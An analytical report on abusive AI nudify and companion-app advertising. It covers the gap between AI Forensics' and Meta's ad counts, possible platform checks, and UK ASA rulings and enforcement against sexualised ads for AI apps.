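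AI Forensics connected 444 apps through the settings of related websites. The apps were not all available at once, and on 11 September 2026, 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. The 27 in Google's store had more than 350,000 combined downloads, according to Patel (2026) in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*.

Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the approved content with pornography. That is a reasonable defence of its first check, but not of its failure to check again. Meta's reviewers had a better opportunity to notice the problem because many of the ads were openly pornographic, whereas Apple's had to find a hidden function in the apps.

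### 84,000 ads or 3,000

AI Forensics matched more than 84,000 ads since January 2026 to the network, or roughly 330 a day if the count ends in mid-September. Meta told Wired that it had identified just over 3,000, about one twenty-eighth as many, and had already removed most of them.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each side searched. AI Forensics looked in Meta's ad library for ads whose wording and other features matched the network's pattern. Meta counted ads linked to the more than 400 domains that Wired had sent it. According to Wired, the ads led to the apps' pages in Apple's and Google's stores. Such an ad need not contain any of the domains, because the app contacts them only after it is installed. A search for ads linking directly to the domains would therefore miss it.

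Some of the 84,000 matches may also be false, since nudify advertisers copy one another's wording. But false matches would explain the whole gap only if about 96% of the matches were wrong, which is unlikely.

Repeated uploads could explain more of the gap. If Meta counted each different ad once and AI Forensics counted every library entry, an average of 28 copies per ad would produce a gap of this size. Meta has not said that it counted this way.

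Meta's other figures suggest that its count was narrow. It acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages connected to the domains, and blocked 209 apps from advertising. The 3,000 ads it counted can have come from at most 3,000 accounts, so at least about 8,600 accounts had no ad in the count. Some of these may have been spares, and Meta may have rejected every ad that others submitted. A total of 84,000 ads would average about seven per account, which seems more plausible for a commercial advertiser.

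The true number of library entries is therefore probably much closer to 84,000 than to 3,000. AI Forensics and Meta could check this by drawing 400 of the 84,000 at random and looking up the account behind each. If 300 belonged to the network, the total would be about 63,000, give or take 4,000. Meta would have to look up the accounts, because many of the apps are gone and the names in the library are unreliable. Bouchaud told Wired that the operator had used "fake payer names".

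Wired also found apparent links between the network and KeLing Technology Limited, a Hong Kong company. According to the U.S. Senate letter to Meta, Meta said it had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025 but that the company had kept trying to advertise by other means. If KeLing was behind the network, the ban did not keep its ads off the platform.

### What would stop more of the ads

Meta could require every advertiser to prove who is paying. At $2 per check, a platform with ten million advertisers would spend $20 million. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of honest advertisers, about 100,000 would have to appeal or stop advertising. The check would help mainly after a ban. Joy Timeline and KeLing are registered companies and could have passed a first check, but once banned they would have had to find somebody else to pose as the payer. The check must also identify the reseller's client,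 since verifying that GatherOne paid does not show whose app it is advertising.

Fining resellers for their clients' violations would give them a reason to check the ads. At a 10% commission, a nudify developer that spends $1,000 earns the reseller $100. If Meta catches one such client in five, the fine has to exceed $500 per client caught for the reseller to lose money on average. Checking need not be expensive. GatherOne says it produces more than 30,000 ads a month. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 1,000 hours a month, or six or seven full-time employees.

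The drawback is that a reseller facing penalties may refuse an entire type of app, as GatherOne has begun to do with face-swap services. In the Cornell and Georgetown sample, such a ban would shut out the 30 apps (about 19% of those tested) that seem to have refused every attempt. Some of the other apps may also have had mostly harmless users.

Testing the apps would be more precise. If the network's 84,000 ads promoted all 444 apps, each app had an average of about 190 ads, so the platform could use one test to decide on many ads. At half an hour per app, testing all of them would take 222 hours. A week's subscription to each would cost about €3,100 in total, at the €6.99 that one app in the GatherOne investigation charged. But developers can change an app after it passes, and repeating the tests every week would take about six full-time testers.

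The testers would have to install each app through its ad, as a customer would. They should use pictures of invented adults, because a test with a child's photo could produce CSAM. Most false positives would be general image editors that fail one of several tests. Their developers could fix the fault and ask for a retest. A clever operator might still recognise the testers and hide the sexual features from them.

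Meta could also hold back ads from new advertisers for a few days. This would have delayed the Kromix ads if they started soon after the page opened. But if 20 of every 10,000 new advertisers were selling nudify apps, the other 9,980 would wait for no reason. A three-day wait would be a nuisance for most businesses, but a charity raising money after a flood could lose a lot of donations.

Letting new advertisers start with a small audience would be easier on them but would do little to stop the worst ads. The ads containing CSAM reached an average of only about 108 accounts each in the EU and the UK, so a limit of 500 accounts per ad would have left most of them unaffected. Meta could instead hold back only new advertisers of AI image and video apps. That would spare almost all other advertisers, and it would have covered the apps presented as pet portrait makers, but not those presented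 as language tutors.

An operator could wait out the delay by opening pages in advance, and the network that AI Forensics found had thousands of pages. So the delay would achieve little unless Meta used the time to install the app and see what it does.

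## Ruling on a complaint about an ad

When ad review fails, anyone in the UK who sees the ad can complain to the ASA. Its staff investigate, and the ASA Council, which acts as a jury, decides whether the ad broke the CAP Code. Because the Council judges only the ad, it needs much less evidence than a court and can uphold a complaint without knowing what the app does or who made the picture.

A typical case began with a complaint about an ad for AI Persona, a chatbot app. The ad appeared in the mobile game Tower War on 2 July 2024. It showed female characters in lingerie or tight clothes, some with labels such as "nurse", "stepmother" and "student", and a suggestive text exchange between a stepmother and her stepchild.

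### From complaint to decision

The ASA first checks that the code applies. The code clearly covers a paid ad inside a game and, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Star players, big stakes*, also covers posts in a company's own social media feed. The ASA's June 2026 guidance, *AI and Deepfakes*, confirms that the rules apply to AI-generated images and that advertisers are responsible for whatever their AI tools produce. The ASA also rules on ads from companies abroad. The law firm Clifford Chance's *The Advertising Brief* describes how the ASA turns to foreign partner bodies and to platforms when it can't act against such a company directly.

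The ASA then turns the complaint into specific questions. The person who complained about AI Persona asked whether the ad objectified women and whether it portrayed someone who seemed under 18 in a sexual way. One complaint is enough to start a case. The six rulings on AI apps discussed here followed 14 complaints, eight of them about the same ad.

The wording of the questions matters because the Council generally answers only those questions. Pheon had two ads with the same script. One complainant thought the character in the game ad looked under 18, and another thought an ad on Tumblr presented its character as a sexual object. The ASA upheld both complaints but did not consider how old the character on Tumblr looked, which nobody had questioned. The ASA can add its own question. In *Oasis Games Ltd*, the complainant objected to sexism in a game ad, and the ASA also asked whether a character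 seemed under 18.

Next, the advertiser and the company that served the ad reply. AI Persona's developer, Metamind AI, told the ASA that a small independent channel had used vulgar content, and that it had cut ties with the channel and suspended its ads in the UK. AppLovin, the ad network, said that its terms prohibited explicit or offensive ads and that it had contacted Metamind to make sure the ad would not run again. Neither company argued that the ad complied with the code, and the ruling doesn't establish which of them could have stopped it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *In-game ad found to objectify women but who was to blame* notes a similar gap in a December 2023 ruling on AI Mirror, a photo editor, which did not pinpoint how the ad had reached players' screens.

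An advertiser can't end the case by withdrawing the ad or by staying silent. Unreasonable delay in answering the ASA normally breaks rule 1.7 of the code. Metamind answered, but it broke a related rule by not giving its business address.

The Council upheld the complaint against AI Persona on both questions. It ruled that the ad must not appear again in the same form and told Metamind not to portray anyone who seemed under 18 in a sexual way.

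According to CAP, an independent reviewer can examine the decision, and in exceptional cases the High Court can too. The ASA sometimes reverses its rulings. In June 2025 it upheld two complaints that a reward scheme run by the bookmaker Ladbrokes resembled the currencies in games such as Fortnite. It later withdrew the ruling because adult loyalty schemes commonly use tokens, as Focus Gaming News' *UK ad watchdog reverses ruling against Ladbrokes Ladbucks campaign* reports.

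### The rules the Council applies

Two of the rules are very general, and the ASA's *GOAT Company Ltd*, a ruling on a sexualised game ad, quotes both. Rule 1.3 requires advertisers to prepare ads "with a sense of responsibility to consumers and to society". Rule 4.1 bans anything likely to cause "serious or widespread offence". To judge whether an ad is likely to cause such offence, the ASA considers its context, medium, audience and product, and prevailing standards. An ad can be distasteful without breaking rule 4.1, and the ASA can't uphold a complaint merely because some people find the product offensive.

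All six rulings on AI apps cite both rules, so the more specific rules are a better guide to what was wrong with each ad. Rule 4.4 bans anything likely to condone or encourage violence or anti-social behaviour. Rule 4.9 bans gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence, and the ASA applies it to ads that present women as sexual objects.

Rule 4.8 bans the sexual portrayal of anyone who is, or seems to be, under 18. CAP's *Harm and offence* makes an exception for ads whose main purpose is to protect under-18s, if the sexual portrayal isn't excessive. A charity could therefore run a campaign showing how nudify apps harm teenagers.

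The rule took effect on 2 January 2018. Earlier rulings had protected only under-16s, according to CAP's *Children sexual imagery*. The statement announcing the rule, on the ASA's website, gave three reasons for it: some adults see under-18s as sexual, some under-18s are pressured to see themselves that way, and the models in the ads need protection. An AI character doesn't need protection, but the other two reasons apply to ads showing one as much as to ads showing a real girl.

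### When an invented character seems under 18

To uphold a complaint under rule 4.8, the Council has to find that the character seems under 18 and that the portrayal is sexual.

The "student" in AI Persona's ad wore a white blouse, a black pleated skirt and backpack straps over her shoulders. A student can be an adult, but the ASA thought the outfit was typical of a school uniform and her face was childlike. It ruled against the ad even though she had the body of a grown woman. Her body, together with the tight blouse and very short skirt, seems to have counted as evidence that the portrayal was sexual.

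Pheon's character had no label or uniform to indicate her age, so the ASA went by her looks, voice and mannerisms, and thought many viewers were likely to take her for under 18. The sexual element came from the bedroom, the way she leaned towards the viewer and what she said. The ASA treated her pyjamas as part of both her childlike appearance and what made the ad suggestive.

Text can suggest an age when a drawing leaves it unclear. In June 2025 the video-game company CTW ran three YouTube ads showing girls drawn in the anime style, in which grown women also often have large eyes and young faces. All three ads contained the words "high school". CTW told the ASA that it had faithfully reproduced the humour of a Japanese television series called High School DxD. The series explains the wording, but the words still suggest school-age characters to someone who has never heard of it. The ASA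 upheld the complaints.

With a real model, the ASA can also find out her actual age. CAP advises that an ad with an adult model can still break the rule if she could appear to be under 18, and it describes two rulings on ads with 27-year-old models. An introduction agency showed one model behind what looked like a lace curtain, above the words "Beautiful women seeking older men", and the ASA upheld the complaint. A clothing company showed the other in pyjamas, with a youthful face and a playful pose, and the ASA did not uphold the complaint. The women may have looked different ages, but the product and the text presumably mattered as well. If so, an ad showing an AI girlfriend in pyjamas is riskier for the advertiser than a clothing ad showing a model in pyjamas, because the app is selling the girlfriend's companionship.

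A developer who labels a childlike character "aged 22" is unlikely to avoid a ruling against the ad. None of these rulings dealt with such a label, but the introduction agency lost even though the person in its ad really was 27.

In July 2026, a TikTok ad for the betting app Midnite showed an AI-generated young man using the app during the World Cup. Rule 16.3 bars anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25 from gambling in an ad or playing a significant role in one. An affiliate, a firm paid to promote a betting company, made the ad. *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the affiliate said the man was not real and therefore had no age. The ASA upheld the complaint on 16 September. *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad* (Evans, 2026) reports that the ASA thought his face, casual styling and excited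 manner put him in his late teens or early twenties.

The affiliate's defence fails on the wording of the rule, because an invented man can seem young. Accepting it would also have let any bookmaker avoid the rule by replacing a young actor with a generated one. Rule 4.8 has the same "is, or seems to be" wording, so the defence should fail there too. But the Midnite ruling doesn't show how the ASA would decide whether someone seems under 18, because an ad showing a man who looks 20 breaks the gambling rule but not rule 4.8.

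Labelling a character as AI-made doesn't help the advertiser either. The ASA noted that Midnite had marked an earlier video of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold as an "ai-generated parody". Browne Jacobson explains that the video still broke a rule against gambling ads that appeal strongly to under-18s, because that rule covers characters as well as people.

The ASA also cleared a Buzz Bingo ad that showed an AI-generated action figure, partly because he was a realistic adult in a plain shirt, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK ad watchdog clears Buzz Bingo use of action figure trend*. The ASA was considering whether he would appeal to children, not how old he looked.

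Age is often hard to judge from appearance. In one monitoring exercise, the ASA looked for people who seemed under 25 in alcohol ads that featured faces. It rated 2.5% of the ads red, meaning a clear breach, and 10.8% amber. If amber means the person's age was in doubt, there were about four doubtful ads for every clear breach.

A survey would make the test firmer. Suppose the ASA had shown Pheon's ad to 400 randomly chosen adults and 40% had thought the character was under 18. The margin of error would be about five percentage points. The Council would still have to decide whether 40% counts as "many viewers", the phrase in its ruling, and it has never said what share that means.

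### An ad for something the app could not do

PixVideo's YouTube ad, seen in January 2026, showed a young woman before and after someone had scribbled over her midriff with a cursor. In the second picture, the scribbled area was bare skin, including under her shorts. The text read "Erase anything", followed by a heart-eyes emoji, and "No creative boundaries".

The developer, Saeta Tech, did not defend the ad but said that its terms prohibited nudity, that its software blocked explicit images and that the app could not remove clothes. The ASA accepted that the app did not permit nude images, but upheld the complaints in March 2026 because viewers would think they could use the app to undress a woman in a photo. It found that by implying this, the ad reduced her to a sexual object and condoned exposing women's bodies without their consent.

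This makes the ASA's task far easier than that of a platform testing apps. The ASA can rule against an ad for a nudify app from the ad alone, even if the developer has hidden the nudify feature or the app is a scam that doesn't have one.

The ASA did not consider whether PixVideo's ad was misleading, although it had done so in the GOAT case, where the ad gave a false impression of how much of the game was sexual. Finding PixVideo's ad misleading would not have addressed what was wrong with it, because the ad would have been worse if its promise had been true.

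This may be the ASA's first ban concerning nudification, but it was not the first on an ad for an AI tool, despite the headline of Decision Marketing's *ASA steps into ‘nudification’ row with first AI tool ad ban*. The AI Mirror ruling came more than two years earlier.

### A cartoon, cropped pictures and a promise of control

A YouTube ad for Aurai AI, a role-play app, showed a clip from an animated film in which a bottle lay on top of a struggling juice carton, with added captions about an "Aurai girl". The complainant thought the ad depicted a sexual assault. The ASA agreed that viewers, whether or not they recognised the film, were likely to think one character was acting on sexual desire against the other's will. In February 2026 it upheld the complaint under rule 4.4 because the ad condoned sexual violence. The advertiser never replied. Google, which owns YouTube, said the ad had broken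 its policies.

SoulTalk, a chatbot app, advertised on TikTok with five AI-generated pictures of women, cropped to hide exactly what the women were doing. Two buttons let the viewer accept or decline a photo from the "AI assistant". In June 2026 the ASA found that the poses and framing strongly implied a sexual act, and that the buttons presented the women as content to select and use. SoulTalk's owner did not reply to the ASA.

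The Candy AI ruling is the most debatable of the six because it rests mainly on the ad's wording. The Facebook ad invited users to design an "AI girlfriend" and promised that they could "control her". EverAI, the advertiser, said the ad contained no sexualised imagery and that "control" meant choosing the character's features from a menu. It added that the menu offered many personalities and that the company advertised the same product to people of every sexual orientation. The ASA replied in August 2026 that the next line, "She will do anything for you", made "control her" a promise about the character's behaviour. It thought viewers would see the character as an ideal partner, and that the ad therefore presented obedience as desirable in a woman.

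EverAI is right that a user wrongs nobody by changing a chatbot's settings. But it was advertising a girlfriend, and it could have described customisation without promising control over her. Its own offer to change the line to "control your experiences" shows this. The ruling is weaker on how viewers understood the ad, because it cites no evidence of their reactions. UKTN's *UK regulator bans ‘offensive’ and ‘objectifying’ AI advert* says the ad prompted "significant complaints", but the ruling refers to only one complainant.

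The ads for AI apps and for CTW's game in the table also broke rules 1.3 and 4.1.

| Ad and date seen | Medium | Specific rule | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Persona, July 2024 | Mobile game | 4.8 and 4.9 | A childlike "student" in a school-style uniform, portrayed sexually; women shown as sexual objects |
| Pheon, April 2025 | Mobile game | 4.8 | Young face, voice and manner in a suggestive bedroom scene |
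| Pheon, April 2025 | Tumblr | 4.9 | A character available to meet the viewer's sexual or emotional needs |
| CTW, June 2025 | YouTube | 4.8 and 4.9 | Young-looking anime girls, the words "high school" and sexual jokes |
| Aurai AI, November 2025 | YouTube | 4.4 | A cartoon clip that condoned sexual violence |
| PixVideo, January 2026 | YouTube | 4.9 | A promise that users could undress a woman in a photo |
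| SoulTalk, January 2026 | TikTok | 4.9 | Women presented as sexual content to accept or decline |
| Candy AI, May 2026 | Facebook | 4.9 | Obedience presented as desirable in a woman |
| Midnite, July 2026 | TikTok | 16.3 | An AI-generated man who looked under 25 in a gambling ad |

### The guidance of August 2026

In August 2026 the ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explained how the ASA would apply the existing code to chatbots, including assistants for work, companionship and health. Legitimate businesses may advertise these products responsibly, even if some people object to them.

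On companion apps, the ASA cites its rulings against ads for sexually suggestive chats and for simulated videos of a user's crush. It warns that an ad for AI dating advice could demean women, or mock a man for needing the advice. An ad for a homework helper might break the code if the tool appears to write a pupil's essay. The ASA also discourages ads that imply a chatbot can replace a qualified therapist or help in a crisis. That could affect companion apps, which often promise comfort as well as flirtation. Pheon's character, for example, offered to be there when the viewer was sad.

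The ASA also advises that a product should deliver what its ad promises. That is sensible for a diet app that claims to count calories from a photo, but it can't be the test for a nudify app.

The guidance does not cover characters who look under 18, so a developer has to consult CAP's separate advice on sexual imagery and children, which does not bind the ASA. The examples in that advice include fashion models, anime characters and a medical training doll, but no AI characters, although the ASA has ruled on two. Adding the AI Persona and Pheon rulings would be a simple improvement.

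### What the rulings leave open

When the ASA upholds a complaint about an ad, it rules on the ad, not the app. In the PixVideo case, it described what the app permitted without reporting any test of the app, so neither campaigners nor the developer can cite the ruling as proof of whether PixVideo undresses people. Legislation, such as the UK ban on nudification tools, governs whether anyone may supply such a tool.

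The Candy AI ruling has a similar gap. The ad showed a menu for choosing the girlfriend's age, but the ASA did not say which ages users could choose, and nobody had complained about that. Readers therefore can't tell from the ruling whether the app offered childlike characters.

The rulings also don't establish whether a picture shows a real person. The ASA does not say whether the woman in PixVideo's ad was a model, a stranger whose photo someone had taken from the internet, or an AI-generated image. If she was a stranger, she has a grievance that the ruling doesn't address. Rule 4.8 applies equally to real and invented children, so police can't tell from a breach whether there is a real child to find.

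The ASA also did not decide in any of the six cases whether children had seen the ad. It can consider targeting separately. In the GOAT case, it found that the company should have aimed its ad at adults and used factors such as users' interests to exclude children, but it did not have to show that a child had seen it.

The number of rulings is a poor measure of how many offensive ads run. Over two years the ASA upheld 11 complaints about in-app ads that objectified women or condoned violence against them, according to Newswav's *Watchdog bans ‘shocking’ ads that objectify women on mobile gaming apps*. Indicator found more than 4,000 nudify ads on Meta in seven weeks. The two counts aren't directly comparable because they cover different media and kinds of ad, but most people who see an offensive ad probably never complain.

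### Whether offence is the right test

Advertisers can fairly object that nobody measures offence. The ASA can uphold a complaint from a single person, and none of the six rulings cites a survey of viewers. Newswav reports a YouGov poll of 6,500 people in which 45% were concerned about ads that show idealised images of women. The poll only weakly supports these rulings, because an idealised image can be entirely innocent and fewer than half of respondents were concerned.

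But the objection affects less of the code than it seems to. Rule 4.8 does not mention offence, so an ad that sexualises a character who seems to be 15 breaks it even if the ad offends no one. Rule 4.4 concerns violence and anti-social behaviour, and rule 4.9 covers harm as well as offence. None of the six rulings rests on offence alone.

Judging harm is subjective too. Nobody has shown that Candy AI's ad made any man more controlling. But if the ASA had to prove such effects by experiment, it could hardly ever apply the rule, and the campaign would be over before the results came in. The ASA has rejected some complaints about young-looking models, but it has made too few rulings on AI characters to show how consistent it is.

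A victim of a nudify app could make the opposite objection, that "offence" is far too weak a word for abuse. The ASA said that PixVideo's ad was likely to cause "serious offence", while the swearing in Aurai AI's ad was likely to cause "serious and widespread offence". Taken literally, this means a few swear words were worse than an offer to undress a woman. A man who uses such an app on a colleague's photo also wrongs her even if the ad that led him to it offended no one.

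The ASA identified the real wrong when it said that PixVideo's ad condoned exposing women without their consent, but it recorded breaches of the rules on responsibility, offence and stereotypes. It could also have raised rule 4.4 on anti-social behaviour, which it had applied a month earlier to an ad featuring a cartoon bottle. Undressing a woman in a photo without her consent is surely anti-social, and the ASA could have described the problem better by finding a breach of rule 4.4, without needing more evidence.

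The code has no adequate rule for an ad that contains CSAM. Such an ad would break rule 4.8, but that rule also covers less serious ads, such as Pheon's, which showed a character in her pyjamas. Anyone who sees an ad containing CSAM should report it to the police or the Internet Watch Foundation, not the ASA. The code is more useful against ads like Pheon's, which prosecutors are unlikely to pursue.

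## Enforcing a ruling against an advertiser

When the ASA upholds a complaint, it tells the advertiser not to run the ad again and publishes the ruling. It can't fine an advertiser that ignores the ruling, award compensation to anyone the ad harmed or order an app store to remove the app. If the advertiser won't cooperate, the ASA depends mainly on platforms to take the ad down.

Haikou Chengfa Technology, the company behind Aurai AI, never answered the ASA. Google said it had taken steps to remove the ad. The ad was probably already gone by the date of the ASA's ruling, 11 February 2026, which was 88 days after the ad's recorded sighting. The ASA referred the case to CAP's Compliance team, which enforces rulings.

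### After the ruling

The ASA's investigators ask the advertiser for a written assurance that it will change or withdraw the ad. If they don't get one, they can refer the case to the Compliance team. Under the procedures CAP published in January 2025, the team normally gives the advertiser only 24 hours, or until the next business day if it writes on a Friday. The advertiser has already had the whole investigation to argue its case, and applying for an independent review does not normally suspend its duty to comply.

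If the ad is still running when the deadline passes, the team can ask the platform to remove it. It can also issue an Ad Alert, which warns media owners about an advertiser or a type of ad. *Influencing change*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists further sanctions, including compulsory vetting of future ads, the loss of some trading privileges and the removal of paid ads from search engines. Vetting suits a company that expects to keep advertising in Britain under its own name, but a developer has little reason to submit to vetting if it can open a new ad account under another name.

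The ASA also lists non-compliant advertisers on its website, but the list is for those that keep making claims on their own sites after repeated requests to change them. A developer whose only breach was a paid ad might never appear on it.

As a last resort, the ASA can refer an advertiser to Trading Standards. The local service for Buckinghamshire and Surrey takes these referrals and can seek formal undertakings from the trader or prosecute, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. Mondaq's *Introduction to advertising law* notes that prosecutions have become less common since councils cut their budgets.

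The bigger obstacle is that this route is designed for misleading ads. When the ASA described referral under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act as its "ultimate sanction", in a November 2026 statement to Mobilegamer.biz's *Fake mobile game ads* (2026), it was talking about ads that show gameplay the real game doesn't have. In 2026 the ASA also ruled against Maxxing, an AI app that scores people's looks and promises to improve them, partly because nothing showed that its before-and-after pictures were genuine. Oddly, that makes Maxxing a more natural candidate for referral than AI Persona, whose ad sexualised a childlike character but was not found to mislead anyone.

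A finding that PixVideo's ad was misleading might likewise have made a referral easier if the company had refused to cooperate.

### How long a ruling takes

The table shows the time between the recorded sighting of an ad and the ruling. Some rulings give only the month of the sighting, so those delays are shown as ranges. The publication dates for PixVideo and Candy AI come from news reports by V2 Radio (*Ad for AI editing app which said it could 'erase anything' banned*, 2026) and UKTN.

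| Ad | How the case began | Seen | Ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mirror | Complaint | September 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 67–96 days |
| AI Persona | Complaint | 2 July 2024 | By the end of 2024 | At most 182 days |
| Aurai AI | Complaint | 15 November 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 88 days |
| PixVideo | Complaints | January 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 46–76 days |
| SoulTalk | Complaint | January 2026 | June 2026 | About five months |
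| Candy AI | Complaint | 13 May 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 91 days |
| Four mobile game companies | Monitoring | 28 April 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 190 days |

Most of the AI cases took two to three months. The game cases, reported in Mobilegamer.biz's *ASA bans misleading mobile game ads from King, Scopely, Dark War Survival* (2026), took more than six months. In another monitoring case, the ASA (2026) investigated a blood-pressure app ad seen on 1 November 2025 and published related rulings 228 days later. These cases may have taken longer because the ASA opened them as part of wider projects.

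There is little evidence of how long the ads run. Pheon told the ASA that its ads had been live for "only a short period". The AI companion ad that the Tech Transparency Project found on the tempura restaurant's page ran for two weeks. If Aurai AI's ad was also meant to run for two weeks, the ruling came at least ten weeks after the campaign would have ended.

An ad has usually stopped running before the ASA rules against it. EverAI had removed Candy AI's ad before the ruling, and Saeta Tech had told the ASA that it had removed PixVideo's ad and suspended all its advertising. The published rulings don't include the dates the ads came down, so readers can't tell whether the ASA's first letter cut a campaign short or arrived after it had finished. Adding the dates of the ASA's first contact with the companies and the ad's last appearance to each ruling would make this clear and take very little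 work.

### A quicker route for obvious breaches

CAP's Compliance team can act without a new ruling if the breach is "clear-cut", meaning that an earlier ruling applies directly or the rules can't reasonably be read another way. Since the PixVideo ruling, an ad that plainly offers to undress women in photos ought to count as clear-cut. The advertiser typically gets two to five working days to fix or withdraw the ad, and may get less if the content is very offensive, illegal or harmful.

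The deadline matters a great deal for a short campaign. Suppose a nudify ad runs for 14 days and reaches 1,000 new accounts a day. Somebody complains after two days, and the team writes to the advertiser three days later. If the team allows five working days (seven calendar days) and the platform removes the ad when the deadline passes, the ad will have reached 12,000 of its 14,000 accounts. With a 24-hour deadline, it will have reached 6,000.

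The team can also go to the platform first if it can't reach the advertiser, or if an ad is clearly fraudulent or likely to harm consumers' health or safety. That wording fits a fake medicine better than a nudify app, because the person in danger is usually the girl in the photo, not the consumer who downloads the app. CAP should add ads for non-consensual intimate imagery to these cases.

The ASA's published totals don't show how many nudify ads, if any, CAP has removed by this quicker route.

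### Advertisers that never answer

The AI Persona ruling and the five later rulings on sexualised ads for AI apps involved six companies. Four replied to the ASA. Haikou Chengfa and Optimize Business, which owns SoulTalk, did not, and they were the only two of the six that the ASA referred to the Compliance team. Glow Up LLC, which owns Maxxing, did not reply either.

The team has to try to reach a company that ignored the investigation, even though the company has probably read the earlier letters and decided not to answer. It looks for a named contact on the company's website, on social media and in the UK company register, and then tries general email addresses, contact forms and registered post. It can also ask the platform to forward a letter.

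The ASA enforced 96% of its formal investigations in 2025, against a target of 97%, according to its *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. The figure covers every kind of advertiser, including well-known British companies that are easy to find and dislike bad publicity, so the rate for AI apps could be much lower. The figure also would not show whether a developer had promised to comply and then returned under a new name.

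There is only indirect evidence on whether any of the AI advertisers broke the rules again. The ASA upheld 11 cases on offensive in-app ads in 2023 and 2024, including one against AI Persona, and later made five rulings on sexualised ads for AI apps. These 16 rulings were against 16 differently named companies, so none shows the ASA catching the same company twice. This is weak evidence that the rulings worked, because a company could have run more ads without anyone complaining, and Meta's experience with CrushAI shows how easily an operator can replace the pages it advertises from.

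Anyone could partly check this by searching the ad libraries for the 16 companies and their apps one month and six months after each ruling. The ASA already collects ads from those libraries, so it is well placed to run these searches, and it could publish the results beside the rulings. The searches would miss most ads inside games and companies that had changed their names.

### What the platforms have agreed to do

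The ASA's arrangement with platforms is voluntary. Under the *Intermediary and Platform Principles*, a company agrees to "act swiftly" to remove an ad when the ASA's Compliance team notifies it that the advertiser has failed to fix or withdraw the ad. This applies only if a published ruling covers the ad or the ad indisputably breaks the code. The company also agrees to answer the ASA's reasonable requests for information about an advertiser.

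Ten companies, including Google, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, took part in a year-long pilot. The ASA's *Intermediary and Platform Principles Pilot Final Report* concludes that all ten carried out the principles that applied to them. The companies supplied the evidence themselves, so the finding is better evidence that they had procedures in place than that the procedures catch most bad ads. Meta ran many thousands of nudify ads during 2025, which is compatible with the finding because the principles on removal apply only once CAP has sent a notice.

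AppLovin and Moloco, the ad networks that served the AI Persona ad and Pheon's game ad, were not in the pilot, so both rulings on AI characters who seemed under 18 concerned ads from networks outside the arrangement. Unity, which served one of the sexualised ads in the ASA's study of games, was not in it either. All three acted once the ASA contacted them, though they had not committed to do so. More platforms have since joined the work on a permanent version, and the ASA has invited interest from about 75 smaller ones. It expected to formalise the arrangement in 2026.

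The principles have two weaknesses. "Swiftly" sets no deadline, and the difference between an hour and five days is large for an ad that lasts two weeks. The principles also deal with ads one at a time, although a nudify advertiser may upload the same video hundreds of times. The ASA told Mobilegamer.biz that an advertiser that repeatedly runs a banned ad, or a very similar one, could face action against its whole account, but described this as something it would explore with the platforms, not a power it already has.

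### Looking for ads without waiting for complaints

The ASA has built its own software, the *Active Ad Monitoring system*, which collects paid ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models pick out the ads on a given topic and flag possible breaches, and staff decide whether to act. The system processed 59.6 million ads and possible ads in 2025, and 68 of the year's 298 formal rulings (23%) began with its findings.

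These numbers provide little information about sexual ads. The ASA's work led advertisers to change or withdraw 22,383 ads in 2025, but all except 399 were for prescription-only medicines, such as weight-loss injections. The 399 covered all other subjects, including gambling and environmental claims. Only 16% of the ads changed or withdrawn in the first half of the year were paid ads, according to the ASA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025). The others included claims on companies' own websites and social media accounts.

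By comparison, Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta in 2025. The figure of 60 million scanned ads therefore doesn't measure how well the ASA polices nudify apps. The comparison doesn't show that the ASA chose badly, because many of the ads Indicator found may never have run in the UK, and a regulator has good reason to spend time on illegal medicine ads.

The Maxxing ruling, part of a continuing project on ads for AI products, is the clearest result on an AI product aimed at young people. One of the two Meta ads showed a teenage boy whose "attractiveness" rose from 39 to 93 after he used the app, and the other gave a girl similar scores. The ASA ruled that the ads were misleading, exploited young people's insecurities about their bodies and promoted harmful gender stereotypes. Neither ad was sexual. The AI Mirror ruling and the six later ones on sexualised ads for AI apps all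 began with complaints from the public.

The ASA could fill this gap with a method it has already used to study alcohol advertising. It collected nearly 6,000 paid ads from early 2025, used large language models to check them against all the alcohol rules, and had staff review the ads the models flagged. About 96% of the ads appeared to comply, according to the ASA's annual report for 2025. Using the same method on ads for AI companion and photo-editing apps would give the first estimate of how often their UK ads break the code. The ASA plans similar studies of gambling and food advertising.

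Monitoring can also get an ad removed without a formal ruling. In its 2024 study of games, the ASA recorded an ad, shown to a test profile set up as a girl, in which the player could choose to stare at a teacher's bottom. The ad also featured a pupil who might well have looked under 18. When the ASA wrote to the companies involved, the advertiser removed the ad from every ad network and Unity blocked it. Some of the other advertisers in the study did not respond, as also happened with the rulings.

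### The American system

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, has a similar weakness. It told Mobilegamer.biz that it can take cases against foreign advertisers but that being abroad may affect whether they comply voluntarily. It can refer a company that refuses to the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the platforms that ran the ads, which gives it more legal backstops than the ASA has. Its two main cases on mobile games, both from 2024, were about how much money players could win, so they don't show how it would treat a sexualised AI character.

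### Should the industry police itself?

The first argument for self-regulation is its low cost. In 2025, a formal investigation cost the ASA an average of £1,227 and an informal one £325. Both are far less than the cost of a court case, though the formal figure was 36% higher than the year before. Ruling separately on 1,000 nudify ads would cost more than £1.2 million, so a ruling is worth most when CAP and the platforms use it to remove similar ads without a new investigation.

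The code is also broad. The ASA could rule on Pheon's character and on PixVideo's implied promise without waiting for Parliament to pass a law about either, and it didn't have to identify a victim.

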